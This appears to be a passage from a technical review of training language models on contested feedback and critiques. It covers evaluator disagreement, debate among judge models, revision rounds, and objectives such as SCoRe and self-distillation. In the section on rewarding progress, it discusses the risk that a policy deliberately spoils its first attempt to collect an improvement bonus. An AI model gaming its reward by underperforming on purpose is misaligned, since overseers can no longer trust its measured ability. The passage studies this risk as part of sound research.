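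None of the experiments above compared the rules on how bland the answers became. The closest evidence comes from a veto rule, and it points the other way. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, wanted models to stop siding with users who ask for advice about their conflicts with other people. Their method, PlurPO, works as follows:

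1. A frozen copy of the model reads the user's message and names three other people whom the user's actions would affect.
2. The model in training writes ten candidate replies. Some answer the message directly, while others take another person's perspective, because otherwise nearly all of them would side with the user.
3. The frozen copy classifies each reply as endorsing the user's action or pushing back. It then simulates whether the user and the three other people would accept or veto that stance.
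4. Replies that everyone accepts become the preferred outputs in preference pairs, with replies that anyone vetoed as the other outputs. The pairs go into a variant of DPO.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 messages in which users said they intended to do something harmful. The share of Qwen3-8B's replies that took an explicit stance rose from 15.7% before training to 85.5% after. Among replies with an explicit stance, the share endorsing the harmful action fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. On ordinary requests for advice, the share of replies with an explicit stance rose from 11.5% to 28.2%.

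The design probably explains why a strict rule didn't produce noncommittal replies here. The simulated people vote on whether a reply endorses the user or pushes back, with no category for a noncommittal reply, so the policy couldn't avoid vetoes by saying little. It might be able to with evaluators who read the whole reply. One model also played all the simulated people, and Kohli's results suggest that even different models make many of the same mistakes. The main comparisons were with special prompts and with a model trained to be neutral, so they can't show whether a veto works better than averaging the same votes. Another drawback is that, on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the trained model more often blamed users whom the forum had cleared.

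Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained the neutral model on pairs in which the neutral reply was always preferred. It took an explicit stance on only 0.6% of the harmful messages, but its replies weren't harmless. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it said that the user's feelings were valid and didn't comment on the cheating. If evaluators who disagree can all accept a neutral answer, a strict rule would produce labels much like the ones used to train this model.

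Other work looks at how much a model's answers vary rather than how bland each one is. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) presented early evidence that standard training may make models less able to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. Ali and colleagues cite a later study in which the preferences of 21 models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. This suggests that the attempts evaluators judge already have little variety before any rule removes more of it.

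### Letting the evaluators confer first

Deliberation can help if one evaluator knows something the others don't. Suppose the evaluator who gave a 3 had checked the figures and found them wrong. The other two would probably lower their scores if they knew, and they should. Earlier studies of debate fit this reasoning. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reviews them and describes a 2024 experiment in which debate helped a judge answer questions about an article that only the debaters could read. The results were mixed on tasks where the debaters had no such advantage.

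In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how debate affects disagreement among judges. Seven judge models from different companies decided whether pieces of code were correct, first independently and then over three rounds of debate. In each round, a judge saw the six others' latest verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. Tests of the code determined which verdicts were right. On the 291 items that every judge completed in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% before debate to 95.2% after the first round and 99.3% after the third. In the first round, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judge had been shown.

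To find out why, Shu repeated the first round with different information. The shares below are for the 280 items that the judges completed under every condition.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Nothing from the others, only a request for a careful second look | 83.6% |
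| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Simply judging a second time produced about 80% of the increase, and seeing the other judges' reasons added only about four percentage points over seeing their verdicts alone. The judges changed about as many verdicts in every condition. What they saw mainly affected the direction of those changes, since even when the verdicts shown were random, 89.5% of changes went towards the majority shown.

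The majority verdict's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4% over three rounds of deliberation. In the first vote, the majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 items, and at least one evaluator dissented on 16 of those. After the third round, it was wrong on 22 items, and the evaluators were unanimous on all of them. If evaluators deliberate first, a rule that drops items with split verdicts will therefore have almost nothing to drop and will keep the errors.

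Even before the debate, a split vote was only a weak sign that the verdict was wrong. The vote was split on 176 of the 291 items, so dropping them all would have removed 160 correct verdicts along with the 16 wrong ones and raised accuracy only to 93.0%. A close vote was a stronger sign. Across all 600 items in the first vote, the majority was right in 65.3% of the 4–3 splits and 85.5% of the rest. When there is a right answer, a drop rule should therefore probably remove only the items with the closest votes. But if the evaluators differ in values, this rule may remove the outputs the developer wanted the policy to learn from.

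Shu's panel consisted only of models, and people may not give way as readily. The judges also failed at some point to return a readable verdict on 309 of the 600 items. Votes on those items were close much more often, so the debate figures describe the easier half.

Qian found that models changed their answers much less on questions of opinion. Groups of two or three models debated 50 political and social questions, and in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons a model's last answer was the same as its first. This is closer to Shu's result than it looks, because only 11.8% of individual verdicts changed in Shu's first round of debate, and a panel of seven can become unanimous when one or two members switch. Qian also found that models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to seek common ground, but in only 10% to 19% when told to challenge the other side. Because reported agreement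 depends so heavily on instructions, a developer who uses deliberation should collect fresh scores afterwards rather than infer them from the discussion.

Some evaluation tools already hold a second vote to try to resolve disagreements between judges. In *ProofAgent Harness*, a system for testing AI agents, a consensus check can trigger this vote (Bousetouane, 2026). But Shu's evidence suggests that a panel of models asked to reconsider will often agree even when none of them has learned anything new.

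A developer should therefore record every evaluator's score before any discussion or second look, and apply the chosen rule to those scores by default. If the discussion turns up something checkable, such as a wrong figure, the developer can verify it and give the correction to new evaluators who haven't seen the earlier votes. Their scores will reflect the correction without being influenced by the majority.

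## Running the revision rounds

After collecting each evaluator's separate verdict and reasons, but before starting revision, the developer must decide who writes the critiques, how conflicting critiques reach the policy, which earlier drafts it sees, how many rounds to run, and when to stop.

### Who writes the critiques

The evaluators who disagreed are the obvious critics. A model is cheaper, but its feedback has to reflect what those evaluators care about. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On one set of tasks that require specialist knowledge, they measured how many of the first attempt's failed requirements the best later attempt met.

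| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier attempts and the news that they failed | 34.4% |
| Its earlier attempts and critiques from a model without the grading rubric | 36.8% |
| Its earlier attempts and critiques from a model with the rubric | 73.8% |

Revising with a critique from a model that didn't know the criteria worked no better than starting over. The figures pool five models with only 30 tasks each, but the gap is large. Critiques based on the rubric reveal some of the grader's criteria, but so does an evaluator who explains an objection. In the business-plan example, a general-purpose critic might suggest a better structure, but only evaluator 3 can tell the policy how short the review has to be.

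### One critique at a time

If each round uses a single critique, the policy never has to reconcile two of them at once. Constitutional AI works this way, with the policy as its own critic. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and applied them to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers the prompt. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
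2. The developers draw a principle at random and instruct the model to identify what is harmful in its answer. The model writes a critique.
3. They instruct the model to rewrite the answer accordingly. In the example, the revision advises against the hacking.
4. The revision takes the place of the original answer, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with a newly drawn principle, for four revisions in all.

Bai and colleagues used the revisions as training data and scored them with models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers caution that such scores become less reliable at the high end. When they read samples, they found that the first revision had almost always removed most of the harm, and the benefit of later ones was less obvious. The evidence for running four rounds instead of one is therefore fairly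 weak. The fall in helpfulness makes sense, since every principle concerned harmlessness and the critiques did nothing to protect other qualities. Similarly, if only evaluator 3 criticised the business-plan review, four rounds might remove nearly all of its content.

Even the largest model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, and its revisions were nearly as harmless when it didn't write a critique first.

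In Imitation learning from Language Feedback, a person writes the critique and decides which fault matters most. Scheurer and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in 2023:

1. A version of GPT-3 summarises a post.
2. One annotator describes the summary's single most important shortcoming.
3. The model writes five revisions, with the post, the summary and the feedback in its prompt.
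4. The model estimates how likely each revision is to have incorporated the feedback, and the developers keep the highest-scoring one.
5. They fine-tune a model to write the chosen revision from the post alone.

This procedure avoids conflicting critiques by asking only one annotator. Annotators agreed on only 70% of simple comparisons between summaries, so another person might well have picked a different fault. The selection in step 4 was also weak. Human evaluators ranked the chosen revision above a randomly chosen one 56% of the time, whereas keeping the longest revision would have achieved 65%. Choosing by length would work poorly for evaluators who disagree about length.

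A developer with several critics could have them comment in turn, much as Constitutional AI applies one principle per round. Many of those principles were similar, so their order probably made little difference. Order matters much more when the critics want opposite things. Suppose evaluator 1 wants every flaw in the business plan explained, which takes 900 words, and evaluator 3 wants 200 words. After each comment, the policy moves the review halfway towards the length that evaluator wants. If the first draft is 900 words and evaluator 3 comments first, the next drafts are 550, 725, 463 and 681 words, and the lengths eventually alternate between about 433 and 667. If the policy fully followed each comment, they would alternate between 200 and 900. More rounds don't settle the conflict, and the final length depends on who commented last.

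The developer could instead merge the critiques into one instruction that the policy can follow, such as "keep the three flaws that would sink the plan and cut the rest". But whoever writes the instruction is deciding how much candour to give up for brevity, and should check that both evaluators can accept the result.

### All the critiques together

The remaining option is to show the policy every critique at once and let it look for a revision that satisfies them all. The closest large experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works as follows:

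1. About five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts candidate statements of the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats this to produce several winners.
3. The participants rank those statements, and the same voting rule selects one.
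4. Each participant privately writes a critique of the selected statement.
5. The first model receives all the critiques, the original opinions and the selected statement, and writes revised candidates. These go through the same simulated vote.
6. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the winning revision and the winner from step 3.

The system therefore combines revision with comparison, since it runs a simulated election among candidate statements both before and after the critiques. The election may matter more than the revision. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that when parts of the system were removed one at a time, the simulated election proved most responsible for statements that groups strongly endorsed.

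In the best-known result, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators had no critique phase, so this result isn't evidence that revision helps. Other experiments tested revision directly, and participants in three sets of groups preferred the revised statement to the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. People may like a statement better after putting work into it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 new participants. All of them wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that never received them. Participants still ranked the statements based on their critiques higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

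The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the size of each side. After the critiques, the statements gave the minority more than its proportional weight, perhaps because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. This was measured by how closely a statement's wording resembled each person's opinion, so it doesn't show whether the minority was content with the statement. Outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether statements included the minority view.

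The participants' views also converged during the process. This means approval can rise because evaluators have changed their minds, even if the output is no better, which is another reason for developers to bring in new evaluators at the end.

The participants disagreed about politics, so many of their critiques must have conflicted. But Tessler, Bakker and colleagues didn't vary how strongly the critiques conflicted. None of the studies in this section tested whether a model given deliberately contradictory critiques reconciles them, follows one or ignores both. The Habermas Machine shows that a model can often improve a text for people who disagree, but we don't know how this depends on the strength of the conflict.

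### The objection to seeking consensus

The Habermas Machine looks for statements that people will endorse, and some critics consider this the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reviews their arguments. One is that optimising for agreement can produce a shallow consensus that ignores conflicts of value. Another, attributed to Volpe, is that Habermas himself saw consensus as a precondition for good discussion rather than its goal. Zaghouani proposes that every group statement include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved. That would suit a citizens' assembly better than a business-plan review, where the user has no interest in a dispute among evaluators. But shallow consensus is a risk in the review too, because evaluators might all approve a version that leaves out the plan's worst problem.

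Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the voting rule. It lets even a slight majority override everyone else, and the evidence that minorities influenced the statements holds only on average. They propose the proportional veto core, which gives each group power to block statements in proportion to its size. A group with a share $t$ of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than a share $1 - t$ of the alternatives to that statement.

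With three evaluators and twelve candidate reviews, a single evaluator can block a review if they prefer more than two thirds of the candidates (at least nine) to it. Each evaluator can therefore block their three least favourite reviews. Evaluator 1 could block the reviews that omit the worst findings, and evaluator 3 could block the longest ones. Neither could block everything they disliked, which the strict rules discussed earlier would allow. Chooi and colleagues tested the idea only on preferences that a language model had generated, so it is unclear how real groups would respond to the chosen statements.

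### Do models act on the feedback?

Early models mostly couldn't use written feedback. Scheurer and colleagues told GPT-3 models to remove up to three specific words from a sentence. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%.

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models with feedback that was always correct and complete. The tasks set requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a specific word in a certain position. After each draft the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. Average success across three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, but Qwen3.7 Plus reached only 69.0%, below the 75.8% of Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller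 model.

Differences in the first drafts don't explain this spread. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than the others. Some models hardly responded to requests about length. When Qwen3 30B-A3B was asked for changes from cutting ten words to adding twenty, its typical change in word count was zero. A policy like that could receive "too long" from evaluator 3 in every round and never shorten the review.

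The strongest models have nearly solved these tasks, in which every requirement is precise and checkable. Models still have trouble with less precise feedback. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions, and it judged that 44% fully met every request, 34% met some at least partly, and 22% met none. In one case, GPT-5.2 was assigned the role of an adviser on side jobs and was supposed to decline off-topic questions, but it answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. Told that it should have declined, it kept arguing the point in all five attempts and changed only which side job it recommended. In coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the attempt that had just failed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never submitted a copy.

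Revisions that met every request sometimes failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had satisfied. This happened more in tasks with many criteria than in coding. It is also the main danger for a contested output, where one evaluator's complaint often concerns the feature another evaluator likes. Satisfied evaluators should therefore also write down what to keep. If evaluator 1 lists the findings that must stay in the review, the policy at least has that information when it revises, and the developer can check each new draft against the list.

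### Training a critic for one policy

A developer can also train a critic to write feedback that the policy will use. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, began by comparing critics of different sizes. A judge model rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average the policy followed them little better and its revisions hardly improved. Given the same critiques, larger policies followed them more closely and improved more.

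They then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for a policy of the same size:

1. The policy writes a draft.
2. The critic writes four critiques of it.
3. The policy revises the draft four times, once for each critique.
4. A judge model reads the prompt, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It considers whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the policy followed it, whether the targeted weakness improved, and whether everything stayed true to the prompt. It then gives a score from 1 to 10, which Kim and colleagues call TAIScore.
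5. The four scores train the critic through group-relative reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much one revision improved the same drafts on WritingBench, a writing benchmark on which the drafts averaged 72.33 points. The policy had no further training at this stage.

| Feedback for the revision | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| TAIScore critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| None | 0.97 |
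| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| Critic trained only on how good its critiques look | 1.90 |
| Critic trained only on how much the output improves | 2.11 |
| Critic trained with TAIScore | 2.78 |

Revising without any critique produced about a third of the best gain. The rest depended on the critique, since one written for another draft was worse than no critique. Fitting the critic to the policy also helped. After training on the revisions, the policy gained 3.63 points with a critic fitted to it, but only 2.29 with one fitted to a smaller model from another family. A model judged both the critiques and the final writing, so some of the gain may reflect traits that models tend to score highly. As a partial check, Claude Opus 4.8 rescored some of the revisions and picked the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts.

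Kim and colleagues tried this only with one critic and one standard of quality. When evaluators disagree about an output, such a critic could read all their comments and combine them into one instruction the policy can carry out. But it might also learn to favour comments that are easy to act on, such as a request to cut a paragraph from the business-plan review, over harder ones, such as a request to explain why the sales forecast is wrong. The judge is meant to penalise trivial critiques, but the developer should still check whether the combined instructions include evaluator 1's objections as often as evaluator 3's.

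### What the policy sees of earlier rounds

In Constitutional AI, each round starts from the prompt and the latest revision, as if that revision were the first answer. Other systems keep every draft and critique in the prompt, which takes more space but gives the policy a record of what it has tried. Yen and colleagues compared the full record with a summary of it. Replacing the record with a summary made little difference in coding and instruction-following, but it lowered success by 6.1 points on the specialist tasks, 7.2 on research reports and 14.4 on medical questions.

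A full history of drafts and feedback can also keep a model repeating itself. Jiang and colleagues took runs in which a small model had started repeating its drafts, and deleted everything from the context except the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. Llama 3.1 8B then produced a new draft 42.2 percentage points more often and GLM-4 9B 49.2 points more often, but their final success rates rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points. With other models and tasks, the same deletion sometimes made repetition more likely.

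When evaluators disagree, the full record of earlier rounds is probably the better default. If the record shows that evaluator 1 objected the last time the policy cut the review to 300 words, the policy may be less likely to make the same cut again. If it starts repeating itself anyway, the developer can try once without the record.

### How many rounds, and when to stop

The useful number of rounds depends on the model and the task. On 30 specialist tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved seven more within five attempts than on its first, and six of those came on the second attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15 more, but only five on the second attempt and one on the fifth. The two models had different critics, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, several models kept improving at hitting an exact length into the later rounds, while most gains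 on required words came early.

Those experiments stop as soon as a draft passes. With contested outputs, the developer can stop when every evaluator accepts the draft, but that never happens if evaluator 1 won't accept fewer than 700 words and evaluator 3 won't accept more than 400. The developer therefore also needs a fixed limit on the number of rounds. Two to four seems a reasonable starting point when people write the critiques, since the Habermas Machine's participants took about 15 minutes to complete one question with a single round of critiques.

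A repeated draft is a good reason to stop early because repetition predicts failure, though it may not cause it. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Among length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, a run made up entirely of repeats had estimated odds of later success about 95% lower than a run with none, after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target.

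The developer should watch for repeated objections rather than repeated drafts, because two drafts of a business-plan review will rarely be identical. Suppose evaluator 1 objects to the cuts, evaluator 3 objects when the policy restores the text, and evaluator 1 repeats its objection when the policy cuts it again. Another round is then unlikely to help, and the developer must settle the conflict or drop the output.

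The last draft isn't necessarily the best. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred the first statement to the revised one about a third of the time. The developer should keep every draft and, after the final round, ask evaluators who wrote none of the critiques to rank them all, including the original.

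## Training on the revision rounds

At the end of a revision round, the developer has the original prompt $x_0$, a first attempt $y_0$, the critiques $c_0$ and a revision $y_1$. The policy wrote $y_1$ from a longer prompt, $x_1$, which contains the original prompt, the first attempt and the critiques. To train on this record, the developer must choose which text to make more likely, and after which prompt. Raising the probability of $y_1$ after $x_1$ makes the policy better at revising, while raising it after $x_0$ makes the policy more likely to write something similar on its first attempt.

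### Four objectives

The table gives each objective for a single revision round. $R(x_0, y)$ is the reward for an answer, $s$ is the DPO score and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of the first attempts.

| Method | Objective | Attempt it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the revision | Raise $\log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$ | First |
| Form a preference pair | Lower $-\log \sigma(s(y_1) - s(y_0))$, with both scored from $x_0$ | First |
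| Reinforce the whole sequence | Raise the expected value of $R(x_0, y_0) + R(x_0, y_1)$ | Both |
| Distil the revision | Raise $\log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$ with coefficient $R(x_0, y_1) - b$ | First |

Scheurer and colleagues used this form of imitation to train a model to write the chosen revision from the post alone. A developer can also train the model to write the revision from $x_1$, which targets the later attempt instead. Either way, the model learns to imitate bad revisions as well as good ones, so someone has to remove the bad ones before training.

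Training on a preference pair also lowers the probability of the draft. If both versions open with the same text, the terms for that opening cancel in $s(y_1) - s(y_0)$, and the update depends only on the text from the first change onwards. If the evaluators prefer the draft, the developer swaps the labels.

Distillation uses the same text and prompt as imitation, but its coefficient can be negative, so training makes a revision less likely if it scores below the baseline. Song and colleagues show that imitation is the special case in which correct revisions get a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0.

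### SCoRe and the trouble with copying corrections

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Gemini models to fix their own mistakes. After its first attempt, the model received a fixed instruction, rather than a critique, saying that there might be an error and that it should correct any it found.

They began with imitation, using Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. For STaR, they fine-tuned only on records in which a wrong answer became right. For Pair-SFT, they matched wrong answers with right ones to the same problem, as if each right answer were a revision. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems and includes two reinforcement learning runs.

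| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on the first attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

Kumar and colleagues identified two reasons why imitation did so little. The first is distribution shift. The training data contained mistakes the model made before training, and the trained model makes different ones. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones.

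The other reason is behaviour collapse, in which the policy settles into one behaviour that fits the data, in this case changing little or nothing. The researchers added examples in which a right answer stayed right, to teach the policy to keep correct answers. With these examples, the Pair-SFT model scored 55.0% on both attempts and changed no wrong answers to right ones or right answers to wrong ones.

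Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift, because the policy is trained on its own latest mistakes. But ordinary multi-turn training still led to collapse. A policy can earn full reward on the training problems by learning to correct a weak first attempt, or by writing the best first attempt it can and then repeating it. The reward doesn't favour correction, and repetition is easier to learn. Accuracy on both attempts rose during training, but the difference between them didn't grow, and the policy soon stopped changing most of its answers.

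SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed in response, has two stages. The first maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x_0, y_1)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x_0)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x_0)\right),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's first attempts have moved from those of the original model $\pi_0$. With a large $\beta$ the first attempts stay roughly where they were, so the policy can only gain by making the second attempt better than the first. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

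$$R(x_0, y_0) + R(x_0, y_1) + \alpha\left(R(x_0, y_1) - R(x_0, y_0)\right).$$

The bonus is positive when a wrong answer becomes right, negative when a right answer becomes wrong, and zero when nothing changes.

The untrained model's accuracy fell 11.2 points between attempts, whereas the SCoRe model's rose 4.4. Most of that difference came from the trained model spoiling fewer right answers. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro gained more from actual corrections. Training raised its second-attempt accuracy from 56.7% to 64.6%, although its first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%.

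Both stages contributed to second-attempt accuracy on MATH, which fell to 61.4% without the first stage and 62.6% without the bonus. But reinforcement learning on the first attempt alone produced slightly better first attempts than SCoRe did. The difference was nine problems out of 500 and may be chance. Still, SCoRe gave no visible benefit to a user who reads only one answer.

### Side effects of rewarding progress

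Kumar and colleagues tested SCoRe only on Gemini models and with only one revision round. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried SCoRe's first stage on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. They attribute this to how rarely the small model revised anything. On coding tasks, 93% of its wrong second attempts were nearly identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the two attempts are almost the same text, a penalty for changing the first also discourages changes to the second. Training did not collapse for a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to write different second attempts. A developer should therefore check that the policy acts on criticism before training it this way.

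Cho and colleagues also warn that rewarding only the improvement could lead a policy to spoil its first attempt on purpose and then fix it. They propose a different total reward, which for two attempts is $\gamma r_0 + (r_1 - r_0)$, where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the rewards for the first and second attempts. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5. The table compares this total with the plain sum and with SCoRe's total, using $\alpha = 2$ as an example.

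| First attempt, second attempt | Plain sum | SCoRe total, α = 2 | Cho and colleagues, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Only the plain sum gives the highest total to two right answers. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, a wrong answer followed by a right one still earns twice as much as two right answers, so the proposed total weakens the incentive to spoil the first attempt but doesn't remove it. SCoRe's total, as written, has the same flaw. In practice, according to Cho and colleagues, SCoRe computes the reward separately for each attempt, in which case a bad first attempt should gain nothing from the later bonus. The rise in SCoRe's first-attempt accuracy on MATH is consistent with this. A developer who uses a single total to reward the whole sequence doesn't have this protection and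 should track first-attempt performance throughout training.

### Carrying the critique into the first attempt

Song and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model critique the answers of the policy, Llama 3.1 8B, and then had Llama answer again. Ordinary group-relative training on both attempts had mostly improved the second, so they tested two remedies.

The first is self-distillation, the last objective in the table of four. The update for a revision is

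$$\left(R(x_0, y_1) - b\right) \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0),$$

where $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts at that prompt. The choice of baseline matters a lot. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and the critiques lead to eight right revisions. Measured against the average revision, every coefficient is 1 − 1 = 0 and the policy learns nothing, even though it usually fails without help. Measured against the average first attempt, every coefficient is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This situation is common when critiques work well. If 95% of revisions are right, about two thirds of groups of eight contain only right ones.

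The update is also biased toward answers that would be unlikely without the critique, because the policy had the critique in its context when it wrote $y_1$. The exact correction multiplies each update by $\pi(y_1 \mid x_0) / \pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$, which is a product of per-token ratios. If each token of a 500-token answer is 1% less likely without the critique, the product is about 0.007, so a few answers with unusually high ratios would dominate training. Song and colleagues got more stable training and better results without the correction, and they accepted the bias.

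Their other remedy is to train the policy to predict the critique. In a second prompt, they show the policy its own attempt and ask for feedback, and they add the loss $-\log \pi(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0)$ to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. This loss does not specify how to fix the answer. The argument for it is that a reward of zero for a failed attempt carries almost no information, whereas the policy can learn from every word of a critique. If the policy succeeds once in a thousand tries, it needs roughly a thousand attempts to get a usable signal from rewards alone.

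The table shows first-attempt results. The first four rows are accuracies on three kinds of puzzle and on MATH problems. The last two are scores out of 10 from a judge model.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on one attempt | Trained on both attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
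| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Ordinary training on both attempts improved the first attempt, but usually by no more than training without critiques did. On Binary Matrix, however, it improved the first attempt by much more. Both remedies helped most on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, and much less on mathematics.

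A further experiment supports the idea that the objective must train the model to use what it learns from the critique in its first attempt. Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, and self-distillation worked less well. With ordinary training on both attempts, first attempts on Knights and Knaves were about equally good with either kind of feedback, so the content of the critiques had made little difference to them.

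The advantage of predicting critiques may not extend to other settings. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the method on mathematics with GPT-4o as the critic. With Qwen2.5 7B, it averaged 39.1% across eight benchmarks, against 39.6% for ordinary group-relative training. With Qwen3 4B, it did better, averaging 62.8% against 61.2%. The researchers were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune the methods they compared it with, but their results fit the modest mathematics gains in the original paper.

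### Practising on failures

When a policy fails twice and then succeeds, ordinary multi-turn training credits the final reward to all three attempts, including the two wrong ones. That credit averages out over many sequences, but it is a noisy way to learn how to revise. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *REVES*, treat the wrong attempts as exercises instead:

1. The policy attempts a problem and revises until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.
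2. The developer keeps the sequences that began with a wrong answer and ended with a right one.
3. Each answer in a retained sequence becomes the basis of two new prompts. One asks for a revision and the other asks whether the answer is correct.
4. The policy trains on these prompts and the original ones with ordinary single-attempt reinforcement learning. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

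The reasoning behind this is that the success rate of the whole revision process equals

$$\sum_z \rho(z)\, V(z),$$

where $z$ is a prompt that the policy meets along the way, $\rho(z)$ is how often it meets that prompt, and $V(z)$ is its chance of answering correctly from there. Suppose a policy gets 40% of first attempts right and recovers from a quarter of its failures. With two attempts it succeeds 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of the time. If it learns to recover from half of its failures, that rises to 70% with no change in first attempts. REVES mainly works on this second term.

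The results for Qwen2.5 7B follow that pattern. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the policy saw the results of public tests and had up to 32 attempts. On MATH500, it had up to four attempts.

| Training | LiveCodeBench, first attempt | LiveCodeBench, with revisions | MATH500, first attempt | MATH500, stopping at the right answer | MATH500, stopping when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 18.0% | 23.0% | 76.1% | 79.4% | 78.6% |
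| Ordinary multi-turn | 19.4% | 25.5% | 75.9% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| REVES | 18.9% | 29.5% | 76.8% | 85.6% | 76.2% |

The three trained policies write first attempts of about the same quality, and REVES is well ahead after revision if an external check identifies correct answers. The last column shows results without that check, when the policy stops once its own confidence is high enough. There, REVES scores below both alternatives and slightly below its own first attempts. On AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition, REVES kept a small lead under the same rule, at 19.6% against 18.7% for single-attempt training. Liu and colleagues included the prompts about correctness so that the policy could judge for itself when to stop. On AIME 2025, adding them to the revision prompts raised the score under this rule from 8.3% to 15.8%, but training on them requires known answers.

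MulFeRL also trains on failures, but it improved first attempts. For each problem, the policy writes eight answers. If some are right and some wrong, ordinary group-relative training proceeds without feedback. If all eight are wrong, GPT-4o summarises what went wrong, and the policy writes eight new answers without seeing the failed ones. The method inserts the summary at the start of the policy's reasoning rather than in the prompt. The policy gets at most two of these retries.

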